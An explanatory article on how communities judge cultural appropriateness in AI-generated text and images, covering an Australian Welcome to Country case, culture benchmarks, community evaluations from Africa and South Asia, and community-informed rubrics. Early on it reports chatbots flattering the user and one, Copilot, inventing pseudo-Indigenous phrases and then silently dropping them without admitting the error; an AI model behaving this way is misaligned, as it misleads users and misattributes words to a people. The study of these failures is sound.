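# Cultural appropriateness in AI outputs: how communities judge it, and whether a system can be taught culture

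## What does it mean for an AI's output to be culturally appropriate?

An AI's output is culturally appropriate to the degree that it fits the values, norms and knowledge of the community it depicts or addresses, as that community understands them. Translators, museum curators and teachers had to think about cultural appropriateness long before computers existed. It has become a problem for AI because chatbots and image generators now produce speeches, lesson plans, stories and pictures about peoples who had little part in building these systems, often for users who cannot judge the results.

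A small test from Australia shows how this can go wrong. The national curriculum requires Australian teachers to cover Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander histories and cultures, and many feel unprepared to do it. In *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education*, Alterator, Maddox and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for a Welcome to Country, using prompts that imitated teachers with more and less knowledge of Indigenous protocol.

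A Welcome to Country opens a formal event. According to Reconciliation Australia's *Acknowledgement of Country and Welcome to Country*, the speaker must be a Traditional Owner, someone whose ancestors lived on and cared for the land where the event is held, or an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person who has the Traditional Owners' permission. The custom comes from a time when people had to ask permission to enter another group's Country, and hosts who gave it also offered safe passage. Reconciliation Australia quotes Professor Mick Dodson, who uses "Country" to mean "all the values, places, resources, stories and cultural obligations" that belong to an area. An Acknowledgement of Country shows respect for the Traditional Owners, and anyone may offer it. The website Welcome to Country quotes Scott Kneebone, a Bangerang man, who compares the Welcome to a birthday host thanking people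 for coming and the Acknowledgement to a guest thanking the host for having them.

ChatGPT enthusiastically called the request "wonderful" and "respectful", then gave guidance for an Acknowledgement while still calling it a Welcome. Copilot explained the difference correctly, but then added unrequested, made-up phrases that looked like an Indigenous language. When the researchers objected, it removed the phrases without mentioning the breach.

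Both texts read smoothly. A non-Indigenous teacher who followed ChatGPT's would have acted as host on land where the teacher was a guest. Copilot invented phrases and attributed them to a people who had never spoken them. La Trobe University's *GenAI and teaching Indigenous history*, a notice about the underlying study, reports that such tools often cut Indigenous knowledge off from its authors and custodians, the people entitled to pass it on.

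Alterator and colleagues also complain that chatbots offer a template for the Acknowledgement, which ought to be personal. But Reconciliation Australia itself publishes suggested wordings, one of them with blanks for the names of the people and the nation, so using a template is not wrong in itself. The organisation also advises speakers to be sincere and, if possible, to do some research on the Country they are acknowledging. Getting the wording from a chatbot is a problem because the speaker can skip that research.

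The article gives examples but no rates, and the systems it describes are more than a year old, so it is better evidence that this kind of mistake happens than of how often current systems make it. *Generative AI and Australian First Nations Representation*, a 2026 study, similarly reports superficial and generalised outputs that tended to treat Australia's many First Nations as one.

### Culture, community, norm

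Anthropologists have never settled on a definition of culture. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, Clifford Geertz (1973) counted eleven definitions in one chapter of a well-regarded introduction to anthropology. People who test AI systems need a plainer definition. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google Research, 2026) divides culture into what people produce (food, clothes, art), how they behave (rituals, festivals, sports) and what they know, believe and value. The last group includes norms, which are shared expectations about how to behave in a situation, such as which hand should pass a dish at the table.

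A community is a group of people who share a cultural identity, which may be based on place, language, ancestry or a condition such as blindness or deafness.

If the community's own understanding is the standard, it can still be unclear who speaks for the community. The Victorian Government advises against naming a specific group in an Acknowledgement where Traditional Owners have not yet been formally recognised, because doing so may privilege one group's interests over others' or lead to disputes. In those areas, a chatbot that named a group would do worse than one that kept the wording general. An output can also be culturally appropriate without being good, because some norms are unjust.

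### Accuracy, politeness and fluency

People easily mistake other virtues, especially factual accuracy, for cultural appropriateness. One of the Australian chatbots planned a lesson on the Second World War in which students would write from the perspective of an Indigenous person, with the instruction to "emphasise empathy". Such a plan could be free of factual errors. Alterator and colleagues object that the exercise could easily produce racist depictions and harm Indigenous students in the room unless a highly informed teacher ran it. Dev and colleagues also distinguish accuracy from appropriateness, asking for responses that both rest on accurate knowledge and respect the relevant norms.

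Inoffensive wording doesn't guarantee that an output is culturally appropriate either. For a physics lesson with Indigenous perspectives, ChatGPT suggested comparing those perspectives with "scientific explanations of flight". A filter for slurs would not catch this, but the comparison places Indigenous knowledge outside science. A system can also avoid offense by refusing to answer, or by writing something so general that it could be about anybody.

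Dev and colleagues warn that a model's fluency in a local language can create an illusion of cultural competence, and with it a false sense of safety. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, give a Korean example. A chatbot that begins its answer with the Korean for "Good question!" may be grammatically correct but still sound awkward, because the opening follows English conversational habits and Korean has an elaborate system of honorifics that reflects social rank. Models can also have some knowledge of a culture but lack the fluency to use it in the local language. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, found that for cultures whose languages have few digital resources, models answered questions about daily life better in English than in the local language.

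### Winks and twitches

Anthropologists use the terms "thin description" and "thick description" to distinguish the surface of an action from its meaning. Geertz took the terms from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who imagined two boys rapidly contracting their right eyelids. One has a twitch. The other is winking at a friend, deliberately passing on a message by a code they both know. A camera would record the same movement in each case. Ryle then adds a third boy, who parodies the wink to amuse his friends and may first rehearse the parody at home before a mirror. A thin description reports only that an eyelid contracted, while a thick description reports what the boy was doing (twitching, winking, mocking or practising), which requires knowing the code.

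Geertz pairs the fable with a story that an informant told him about Morocco in 1912. Raiders robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. A traditional trade pact entitled Cohen to damages, so he went with an allied sheikh into rebel territory, and after long talks the raiders' tribe agreed to pay five hundred sheep. No one disputed that he had the sheep, but the French, who had officially abolished the pact, saw a man driving a flock out of enemy country. They accused him of spying, imprisoned him and took the sheep.

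Thin evaluation of an AI's output checks what an observer can see, such as whether a picture shows an object correctly. Thick evaluation examines what the output means to the people it depicts. Researchers have tried thick evaluation in workshops with South Asian participants.

Geertz was arguing against the anthropologist Ward Goodenough, who held that a society's culture consists of whatever one must know or believe in order to act acceptably to its members. If so, a patient observer could write down the rules, and anyone who followed them could pass for a native. Geertz replied that culture is public, something people enact and read in one another's conduct, and that writing such rules only leads to disputes over whether they capture what people think or merely simulate it. Much the same dispute applies to language models. Asking whether members of a community would accept an output is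 close to Goodenough's test, and a system could pass it by imitation. Asking members what they take the output to mean is closer to Geertz's view, and they may rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they use but cannot fully state.

### What the benchmarks count as culture

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score and compare models. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined twenty cultural benchmarks and found four ideas of culture in them: knowledge, preference, dynamics and bias.

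Culture as knowledge means facts and traditions that a person can recall. For the BLEnD benchmark, Myung and colleagues asked people from 16 countries and regions 500 questions such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" A model's answer counts as correct if it appears among the answers those people gave. In 2024, the models averaged 79% on the United States in English and 12% on Ethiopia in Amharic. Those scores are now out of date, but the human answers remain informative. On average, only about three out of five people from the same place gave the most popular answer, so even questions about things like snacks seldom have one correct answer within a culture.

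The category of preference includes shared moral and social attitudes. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) contains about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Michael eagerly empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The benchmark labels this unacceptable in Egypt, where a guest should leave a little food as a sign of abundance and appreciation. As with Ryle's wink, the meaning of the act depends on a local code, which here conflicts with Michael's good intentions, but the benchmark reduces the judgment to yes, no or neutral. The rule came from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that draws on interviews with communities. The crowd workers who checked a sample of the stories were from the United States, Mexico and India. They could confirm that the answer followed from the rule, but that is weaker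 evidence than an Egyptian confirming the rule itself.

AlKhamissi and colleagues use "dynamics" to mean culture as something people perform, which varies with who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion. A task that tests this might be to write an e-mail in Korean asking the head of your department for a week's leave. Oh and colleagues note that Korean e-mails to a superior often open with a seasonal greeting or a remark about the weather, and that evaluators rarely look for these openings. A grader would have to judge the whole message, including its honorifics, and several quite different messages could be right.

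Finally, research on bias treats culture as a source of stereotypes that a model may repeat. BBQ, a question-answering benchmark, tests for this. An invented question in its style might read, "A customer from Lagos and a customer from Oslo left the shop at closing time. Which of them had not paid?" Nothing in the story answers the question, so a model that picks either customer is adding its own prejudice.

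The sorting is rough. BLEnD appears under both knowledge and dynamics, and CoCo-LM, listed under dynamics, is a method for training language models, according to its title. However, the main criticism does not depend on how each entry is sorted. AlKhamissi and colleagues find that most prominent benchmarks rely on knowledge and preference, the two ideas that are easiest to score. They also fault benchmark designers for treating a country as one culture, letting a few annotators represent a whole group, and taking the majority's answer as the truth where members of a culture disagree.

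### Tests that look neutral

Oh and colleagues think the problem extends to tests that nobody calls cultural. They cite a finding that 28% of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, requires culturally sensitive knowledge, and that accounting for this can change how systems rank. The choice of task also matters. Sorting beer reviews into favourable and unfavourable is of little use where alcohol is illegal, while mainstream evaluations seldom include polishing the English of non-native speakers, which millions of people need. In other research they cite, Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the midpoint of a satisfaction scale while Americans readily gave high scores, so the same score can reflect different degrees of praise.

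Dev and colleagues class some requests as "culturally agnostic", such as asking for the boiling point of water in Fahrenheit. Few countries still use Fahrenheit, but the answer is the same for anyone who asks, which seems enough to show that some questions can be answered without considering culture. Oh and colleagues support their case largely with comparisons between whole nations and regions, the same shorthand that AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise. Oh and colleagues' conclusion still holds despite both points, because they only ask evaluators to examine every choice for cultural assumptions, and an evaluator may find none that matter.

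### How a model is trained, in outline

Cultural assumptions can enter a model at several stages. The first is pretraining, when the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. It learns grammar, facts and habits of phrasing, and does so best where people have written a lot. Myung and colleagues trace the gaps they found to this stage, because outside a few well-documented regions such as North America, hardly anyone writes down what people keep in their backyards. ChatGPT's mistake may have a similar origin. Australian organisations put Acknowledgements on their websites and in their e-mail signatures, so a model's training text can include many of them. A Welcome may be a song, a dance or a smoking ceremony before a live audience, which leaves far less text.

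Post-training is the later part of training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on example answers, collect ratings of its replies, and adjust it towards the replies that score well. Raters apply their own standards of manners and their own habits in using a rating scale. They may also reward agreeable replies, which would help explain the eagerness to please that Alterator and colleagues found in both chatbots.

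Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand well-written Korean business letters. Developers rely on it during post-training, but outsiders such as universities and community organisations can also fine-tune a model that a company has released for others to adapt.

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an output. For the Australian request, the criteria might include whether the reply explains who may give a Welcome and whether it names a source for every phrase in an Indigenous language.

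An AI judge is a model that scores outputs in place of a person, usually with a rubric in its instructions. It can score thousands of outputs in the time a person needs for a few. But it has had the same kind of training as the models it scores, and a judge that cannot tell a language's real words from invented ones will accept the invented ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues warn that using models as "cultural judges" without outside validation compounds the older mistake of letting a handful of annotators represent everyone.

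## What do members of a culture notice that fact checks miss?

Members of a culture notice true details in the wrong place, scenes that would never happen, insulting pictures, and stories about them that could be about anyone. They also catch plain errors that an outsider would not think to look up. In four studies from 2025 and 2026, people reviewed AI-made stories or pictures of their own communities and explained what was wrong, and their complaints overlapped a good deal.

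The most detailed of the four studies is about stories of living with diabetes. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, recruited 19 people from five communities: the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Kikuyu and the Luo of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana of Mozambique. Seven language models wrote 199 short first-person stories on topics such as snacks, traditional food and exercise, in Portuguese for Mozambique and in English for the other communities. Each story had four paragraphs, and an image generator illustrated every one.

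Each evaluator reviewed about forty stories about their own community. They highlighted the phrases and parts of pictures that influenced their judgement, marked whether each was connected to their culture, and scored the whole story from 0 to 100. They then explained and debated their choices in fifteen focus groups, three for each community. The researchers used these discussions to identify eight ways the stories went wrong. They also had AI judges score the stories, with uneven results.

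A cultural marker is a detail that points to a culture, and Ochieng and colleagues sort markers into five kinds. Referential markers are names, foods, places and objects. Procedural markers concern how people do things, such as preparing a dish or getting exercise. Contextual markers concern whether a detail suits the occasion. Socio-geographic markers are the clinics, markets, houses and roads of a particular place. Linguistic register covers dialect, forms of address and tone. A fact checker can verify most referential markers, since anyone can look up a dish or a town, but reference books contain much less about when people eat the dish or how they would talk about it.

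The evaluators marked 18,805 details and judged most of them to fit. They found 14% of the details they marked in the text and 26% of those they marked in the pictures out of place. A detail that three people marked counts three times. The figures don't cover anything missing from the text or pictures, because evaluators could only mark what was there.

### Errors an outsider would not look up

Some of the problems the evaluators caught were factual errors. Models put sadza, a Zimbabwean maize porridge, into stories about the Kikuyu, the Luo and the AmaXhosa, and evaluators from all three communities objected independently. Kenyans eat much the same porridge but call it ugali. Ochieng and colleagues call this substitution, because a detail from one community replaces a detail from another.

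The errors they call hallucinations include real words paired with invented practices. One story presented umxhentso, a traditional Xhosa dance, as food. An evaluator thought no human storyteller would make that mistake. A Hausa story recommended boiling tuwo shinkafa, a rice dish, instead of frying it. Hausa cooks don't fry the dish, though a dietitian might well approve of the advice for someone with diabetes.

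Stories that models write about India contain similar mistakes. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to comment on stories about the places they came from, and grouped the comments under seven headings: factual errors, cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios, clichés, oversimplifications, linguistic errors and logical errors. Then 108 annotators from 71 places applied these headings to 540 stories that six models had written in English and 13 Indian languages.

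The annotators' instructions define a factual error as one that anyone could disprove from a source such as Wikipedia. One story described Latur, a drought-prone district, as agriculturally prosperous. Spotting a cultural inaccuracy takes local knowledge. In one story, a wedding guest wore the mundavalya, an ornament that only the bride and groom wear. In another, stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar, a Sikh holy place, sold chicken tikka, though serving meat there would violate religious custom.

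The boundary between cultural and factual errors is less firm than the definitions suggest. The instructions illustrate a cultural inaccuracy with a sentence that credits Andhra Pradesh with the Kanjeevaram sari, which comes from Tamil Nadu, but an encyclopedia would also reveal that error. In such cases, local people suspect that a sentence needs checking, and a fact checker could then check it.

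The annotators marked something in 88% of the stories, with an average of 5.42 marks per story, or roughly one for every five sentences. These rates are high partly because the instructions asked them to mark anything awkward or out of place as well as outright mistakes, and because only one person read each story. Spelling errors count too, as do plot errors such as a school bus whose conductor hands out tickets. In English the most common fault was cultural inaccuracy, at 0.8 per story, while in the Indian languages it was faulty language. Stories about towns of fewer than 100,000 people had about one more fault each than stories about cities of over a million.

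### True details in the wrong place

Many details were real and belonged to the right culture, but did not suit the occasion. One Mozambican character wore a hat to a medical appointment. An evaluator explained that nobody enters a hospital wearing a hat, because people consider it disrespectful. Ochieng and colleagues class this as a norm violation.

A detail can also be correct but unrelated to the story around it. In one story, a character had a Kikuyu name but the surrounding details came from other cultures, so the name felt "thrown in". The researchers call this "forced insertion". They use "cross-modal inconsistency" for text and pictures that contradict each other, such as a hypothetical paragraph about a village stall beside a picture of a supermarket.

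*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports similar objections to pictures. The researchers worked with 37 people, 15 in India and 11 each in Pakistan and Sri Lanka. The participants wrote their own prompts, typically combining an identity with a local landmark or event. They commented on the resulting pictures alone and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers did not define a "good" representation, because they wanted to learn what people would look for.

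Qadri and colleagues found five dimensions in participants' comments. The simplest is incorrectness. Sri Lanka has only one Lotus Tower, and participants could not get a correct picture of it, an error anyone with a photograph of the tower could confirm. The other four are missingness, specificity, coherence and connotation, and judging them requires some knowledge of how people live.

A picture is coherent when everything in it belongs together. Participants rejected a picture of people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, because nobody does that there. Another picture showed women wearing jewellery at a press club in Pakistan. A participant pointed out that women go there to protest, but these women looked ready for a picnic. A Sri Lankan found Tamil clothes and Chinese-looking lanterns in a picture of the Sinhalese New Year. A fact checker who examined each object separately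 would find no fault, because every object in these pictures exists.

The "unlikely scenarios" in the Indian stories are a similar problem in prose. A character in Bangalore strolls through Cubbon Park after work despite living far away. Anyone who knows how long people there spend commuting would find this hard to believe. The streets of Pune fill with decorations for a single wedding, which led one reader to ask how rich the person could be.

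Details also go out of date. An Indian participant in the workshops remembered a mother and grandmother covering their heads, but had not seen women in Punjabi villages do so recently. Another story showed people in Kathmandu bartering apples for grain, and a reader asked whether it was set in the Middle Ages. Encyclopedias and old photographs would support both details, so a fact checker might count them as correct.

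Participants used "specificity" to mean that a detail should belong to their own group, not just to the region. One Indian participant could tell a Marathi sari from those of other regions, and a Pakistani participant thought the long dresses and hijabs in one picture looked more Arab than Pakistani.

Members of a culture also notice language that belongs to another place. The Mozambican stories were in fluent Portuguese, but an evaluator noticed how often the models used the gerund, as Brazilians do. For "I am eating", a Brazilian says *estou comendo*, while the usual form in standard European Portuguese is *estou a comer*. Ochieng and colleagues call this register conflation. A grammar checker that accepts both forms would not flag it. An Indian story called an aunt *Phuphaji*, which means the husband of one's father's sister. That mistake is easier to verify, but only for someone who suspects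 that the language has separate words for relatives who share one word in English.

### When nothing is false

The evaluators criticized some stories that contained no obvious mistakes. An AmaXhosa evaluator described one as "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". A Luo evaluator called another "not grounded culturally", and a Xichangana evaluator reported finding no cultural markers at all. Ochieng and colleagues call this problem omission. A fact checker would find no errors in such a story, because it contains nothing about the culture that could be wrong.

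The scores suggest that omission may matter a lot. Xichangana and AmaXhosa evaluators judged similar shares of the details they marked to be out of place (31% and 32%), but the Xichangana stories scored 24.5 out of 100 on average and the AmaXhosa stories 62.8. The share of wrong details therefore cannot explain the difference. Xichangana evaluators each marked about seven fitting details in the text of a story, compared with ten to fourteen for evaluators in the other communities. Omission is probably not the whole explanation, because the Xichangana stories were the only ones in Portuguese, and Ochieng and colleagues warn against reading too much into differences between communities.

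Bhagat and colleagues measured the trade-off between including cultural detail and avoiding mistakes. They had GPT-4 count the culture-specific items in each story, such as dishes, garments and rituals, and compared the count with what the annotators had marked.

| Model | Faults per story | Cultural items per story | Share of items misrepresented | Relatability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
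| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama made the fewest errors per story, but it included about half as many cultural items as Gemini and got a larger share of them wrong. Readers found Gemini's stories easier to relate to. Across all the stories, the number of errors predicted relatability only weakly, with a rank correlation of −0.27, where −1 would be perfect. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so their ranking is mainly of historical interest.

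The language of a story has a similar effect. Stories in English averaged 0.8 cultural inaccuracies. Stories in the languages with the least digital text averaged 0.4, but they also contained fewer cultural items. Judged only by cultural inaccuracies, they would rank best, although the annotators marked about four times as many faults of all kinds in them as in the English stories.

Qadri and colleagues call absence "missingness." A Sri Lankan participant noticed that the pictures never showed post offices, railway stations, local food or even beaches, though the country is an island. No single picture of Sri Lanka has to include a beach, so only someone who looks through many pictures and knows what could have been there can notice the failure.

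Vague wording can erase a culture in the same way. Bhagat and colleagues' participants objected to "Kolkata fish curry" where a Bengali would name the dish, and to *rangoli*, a general Indian word for decorative floor patterns, where the story should have used the Bengali *alpana*. They classed such cases as oversimplification.

Omission is the most open to dispute of these failures. People with diabetes go for walks in both Nairobi and Lisbon, and a true account of a walk might contain nothing local. The evaluators were asked to look for culture, so they may have been less patient with a plain story than someone who only wanted advice about snacks. Ochieng and colleagues did not test whether readers understand or trust a culturally richer story more.

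Adding more cultural markers also causes problems. Bhagat and colleagues' participants complained of clichés, such as a household in South India that wakes to the smell of filter coffee, though many people there prefer tea. In another story, a meal in Amritsar combined rajma chawal with sarson ka saag, dishes that outsiders associate with the region but that people do not usually eat together. One participant said the writer of such stories could not be from India. A developer who instructed a model to add local colour would probably get fewer omissions but more clichés and forced insertions.

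### Stereotypes, and who minds them

The remaining failure on Ochieng and colleagues' list is stereotyping, in which a story or picture reduces a community to a few stock images. It often involves no false statement. Pakistani participants in Qadri and colleagues' workshops objected that every man in a set of pictures had a beard. Plenty of Pakistani men do, but together the pictures repeated a Western idea of the country. Another complaint was that no picture showed women, which made one participant feel that outsiders saw Pakistanis as people "from the 19th century". Qadri and colleagues call what a picture suggests beyond what it shows its connotation.

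Whether a stereotype hurts depends on whom it depicts. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) involved 59 people from 19 countries in workshops and evaluations. In the main test, small groups from eight countries, each including one of the researchers, rated 312 pictures Google's Gemini had made of subjects such as breakfasts, families and birthdays. They found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and called about half of those demeaning.

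The Ugandan group judged 60% of the pictures of its country demeaning. Gemini had drawn villages and poor people even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One evaluator objected to grass-thatched huts in 2025, and one feared that the pictures would keep tourists away. The Swiss group found stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland, so an automatic count of stereotypes would have made Switzerland look like the worse case. But the group found none of them demeaning, because the pictures showed the idealised Switzerland that the country promotes to tourists.

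The groups were too small for their percentages to represent whole countries. In the Nigerian group, which called only 3% of its pictures demeaning, the two men accepted a picture that the woman found demeaning. She was the only one of the three who still lived in Nigeria. In the South Korean group, only the youngest member objected to faces with double eyelids, which she connected with the pressure on Koreans to look a certain way. Among the Swiss, only the German speaker noticed that some of the "Swiss" costumes were Bavarian lederhosen, while the French speakers took them for Swiss.

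People can also agree on what a picture shows but disagree about what it should show. In Qadri and colleagues' Pakistani workshop, one participant defended pictures of women in traditional clothes, saying they represented the culture and not a small minority. Another replied that one picture in four could show a woman from modern society. A third said that ambassadors would want a flattering picture of Pakistan, whereas the group wanted to see its stray cats and electricity poles. No fact could settle this argument, because everything the group wanted shown exists in Pakistan.

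Some participants objected to pictures without being able to explain why. Several in Qadri and colleagues' study could say only that "there's a vibe", and a Swiss participant in one of Kiden and colleagues' workshops found the pictures "kind of off". This looks like tacit knowledge. The Swiss participant also wondered whether knowing that a machine had made the pictures had biased her. The same doubt applies to all four studies, since none of them mixed in stories or pictures by people from the community to see how many complaints those would attract. This doubt weakens the specific objections, such as the one about the hat, less than the vague ones.

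Kiden and colleagues planned to turn a long list of cultural elements into a benchmark, but gave up after workshop participants, especially those with expertise in cultural studies, warned against a universal test.

### Knowing the fact and still getting it wrong

To test whether models misrepresent a culture because they lack information about it, Bhagat and colleagues turned the annotators' corrections into quiz questions. One story placed the statue of Paona Brajabashi, a hero of the Indian state of Manipur, at the Polo Ground, and an annotator pointed out that it stands at the Khongjom War Memorial. That correction became a question about where in Manipur the statue is. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and 61 people checked them, improving some and discarding others, which left 1,683.

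The six models averaged 77% on the English questions and 60% on those in Indian languages. They did about as well on questions that came from their own mistakes, averaging 76% in English, so a model could usually supply the fact it had got wrong in its own story.

The quiz scores somewhat overstate what the models know, because models can guess the answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. These make up 43% of the English set and 28% of the Indian-language set, which may account for part of the gap between the two scores. But guessing alone would earn little more than a fifth of the marks in English, so the main result stands. Ignorance explains more of the mistakes in some other cases, such as Aya 32B, which correctly answered only 36.5% of the Indian-language questions about its own mistakes.

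A question about the statue's location also signals that the location matters, whereas a writer in the middle of a scene has to notice this unprompted. Benchmarks of cultural knowledge such as BLEnD, which covers everyday topics like snacks, use the same kind of direct question, so a good score on one is weak evidence that a model will write well about the culture.

### Which failures recur

Details from a neighbouring or better-known culture appeared in all four studies, such as sadza in Kenya, Chinese-looking lanterns in Sri Lanka, the word *rangoli* in Bengal and lederhosen in Switzerland. Details that belonged to a different occasion also appeared in all four. For example, Kiden and colleagues' Mexican group found everyday scenes full of Day of the Dead decorations and suspected the influence of the Pixar film *Coco*. Stereotypes were equally common. Stories and pictures with too little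 detail troubled evaluators in Africa and South Asia, and one of Kiden and colleagues' participants tried almost every image generator without getting a recognisable picture of his people, the Rohingya.

This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than four independent findings would be. Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University worked on both the African and the Indian study, and three of the models that wrote the African stories also wrote Indian ones. Ochieng and colleagues cite both the Indian study and *Back to the Communities*. The researchers also chose the categories, though the complaints came from evaluators on different continents.

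Other failures depend on the material. Only the African study combined text and pictures, so only it could find mismatches between them. Faulty grammar and broken plots are specific to written stories, and problems like the Brazilian gerund arise in languages that several countries share. How insulting people find a stereotype varies most of all, as the Ugandan and Swiss groups showed.

The types of failure thus seem to carry over from one community to another much better than the instances do. A developer would probably find most of Ochieng and colleagues' eight headings useful in a new community, though nobody has yet shown that they hold for subjects other than diabetes. But a developer who knew only the heading "norm violation" could not guess that it covers a hat in a Mozambican hospital, and would need to ask people in Mozambique to find that out.

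## How can a community's judgement be turned into a test?

A company that updates its image generator several times a year cannot hold new workshops in every community each time. It needs a test that someone else can apply to pictures the community hasn't seen. Researchers can build one by asking members what matters in a picture and why, writing the answers down as criteria, and checking whether the criteria reproduce the members' verdicts. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) did this with three communities in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. Their criteria matched the majority's verdict on more than 80% of pictures of single objects, such as a cane or a sari. That match is less impressive than it sounds, and the criteria leave out whatever the members strongly disagreed about.

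### Define, build, apply

Political scientists have a similar problem with democracy, which nobody can observe directly and people define differently. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) separates disputes about what a concept means from disputes about whether a score captures it. One of its examples is Mexico before 2000, the year its long-dominant party lost the presidency. Suppose an index gives the country five points out of ten for democracy. One critic might object that the index relies on poor election records, which better records would fix. Another might object that democracy includes economic equality, which the index ignores. Better records wouldn't resolve this second objection, because it is about what democracy means.

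Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who test AI systems face the same problem, and they adapt Adcock and Collier's framework for them. It has three steps:

1. Systematisation turns a loose idea into an explicit definition, which connects the idea to things an observer can detect.
2. Operationalisation turns the definition into an instrument, such as instructions for human raters or a program that classifies texts.
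3. Application uses the instrument on a sample of outputs to produce scores.

Researchers should question the result of each step and go back when they find a fault.

Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans a social group as an example. In the first step, the researchers choose which groups to consider and list the forms that demeaning text takes, such as comparing people to animals or to a disease. They also decide how to combine these forms into one measure, for instance by counting how often they occur in a text. In the second step, before scoring any text, they decide who will do the counting (linguists, members of the groups or crowd workers), write instructions with examples and counterexamples, and train the raters.

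A community can lead the first step without technical training because that step involves only decisions about meaning. In Wallach and colleagues' example, disabled people might point out that the list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational". A person needs experience of hearing that word to notice the gap.

Developers often skip this step and go straight from a vague idea to an instrument. Decisions about meaning are then built into the instrument, where outsiders can hardly find them. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotyping benchmarks whose designers started from only a general definition. The crowd workers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, and they could disagree. The Pakistani participants who complained that every man in a set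 of pictures had a beard were raising the same question.

A test can fail even when its definition is good. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes such failures as slippage between the levels, as when the raters' instructions leave out part of the definition. Wallach and colleagues add that using a sound measurement can still cause harm. A developer who blocks every text with a high score for demeaning language may also deny help to members of the group who want to write about their own lives.

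### From remarks about canes to seven criteria

Johnson and colleagues worked with 10 blind or low-vision people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala, and held the workshops between December 2024 and April 2025. Members of the research team who belonged to these communities chose two objects for each:

- **Blind and low-vision people in the UK:** the guide cane, which its user holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading notes in raised dots.
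- **Tamil Nadu:** the mridangam, a two-headed drum, and pallanguzhi, a board game that two people play with shells or seeds.
- **Kerala:** the Kasavu sari, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat also known as a snake boat.

In the British workshops, each blind participant brought a partner, usually a sighted friend or relative. The facilitator read out a description of each picture, and the participant could ask the partner for more detail. A blind member of the research team had written a template for the descriptions, so that they always gave a cane's shape, material and colour. Participants imagined that a media company was collecting pictures for people who make slides. They decided whether the company could show each picture or should never show it, and explained why.

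The researchers had collected photographs and AI-generated pictures. One showed a deep brown wooden cane with a curved grip, another showed a cane bent at a right angle, and a third showed two parallel sticks coming out of a single handle. After going through the pictures, participants listed what a correct picture had to show, and the facilitator asked which of these features could vary.

Participants drew on their own experience of using canes to judge the ones in the pictures, for example by imagining how they would hold them. They also complained that some looked like walking sticks, which have a different function, material and handle. They found this disappointing as well as misleading, because walking sticks are mainly used by sighted people and the pictures left out an object that belongs to blind people's own culture.

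The researchers then sorted the remarks into visible features and the reasons participants gave for caring about them. They dropped features that participants strongly disagreed about or considered less essential. Seven criteria remained, grouped under two themes:

| Theme | Criteria |
|---|---|
| The cane must work for a blind person | It is not deformed |
| | Its handle is not curved |
| | It looks like a long stick, about five feet |
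| | Its body has white sections |
| | It has a tip at the bottom |
| Nobody should mistake it for another object, especially one that sighted people use | It is not a wooden walking stick |
| | It has no decorative stripes, like those of a candy cane |

The Indian participants, who met in groups of four or five, had much the same two concerns. People from Tamil Nadu wanted to see the leather straps along the body of the mridangam, because players use them to tune it. A participant from Kerala said of the Kasavu sari that "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree".

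The themes are close to thick evaluation because they explain what a feature means to the people who use the object. The criteria are thin, and someone who knows nothing about blindness can check most of them. Turning the themes into criteria allows the test to be used elsewhere, within limits. Johnson and colleagues caution that workshops in Tanzania, for example, might produce different criteria for the same cane.

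### One fault is enough

A picture counts as culturally appropriate only if it meets every criterion. Johnson and colleagues chose this rule because it is simple and gives a yes-or-no answer that they could compare with the participants' verdicts.

The rule is severe, and more so when the list of criteria is longer. If a generator meets each criterion 90% of the time and the faults occur independently, about 48% of its pictures would pass a list of seven criteria (0.9⁷). About 59% would pass the five criteria for the Kasavu sari, but only 35% would pass the ten for the snake boat. A lower pass rate for the boat would therefore not by itself show that generators draw boats worse than saris.

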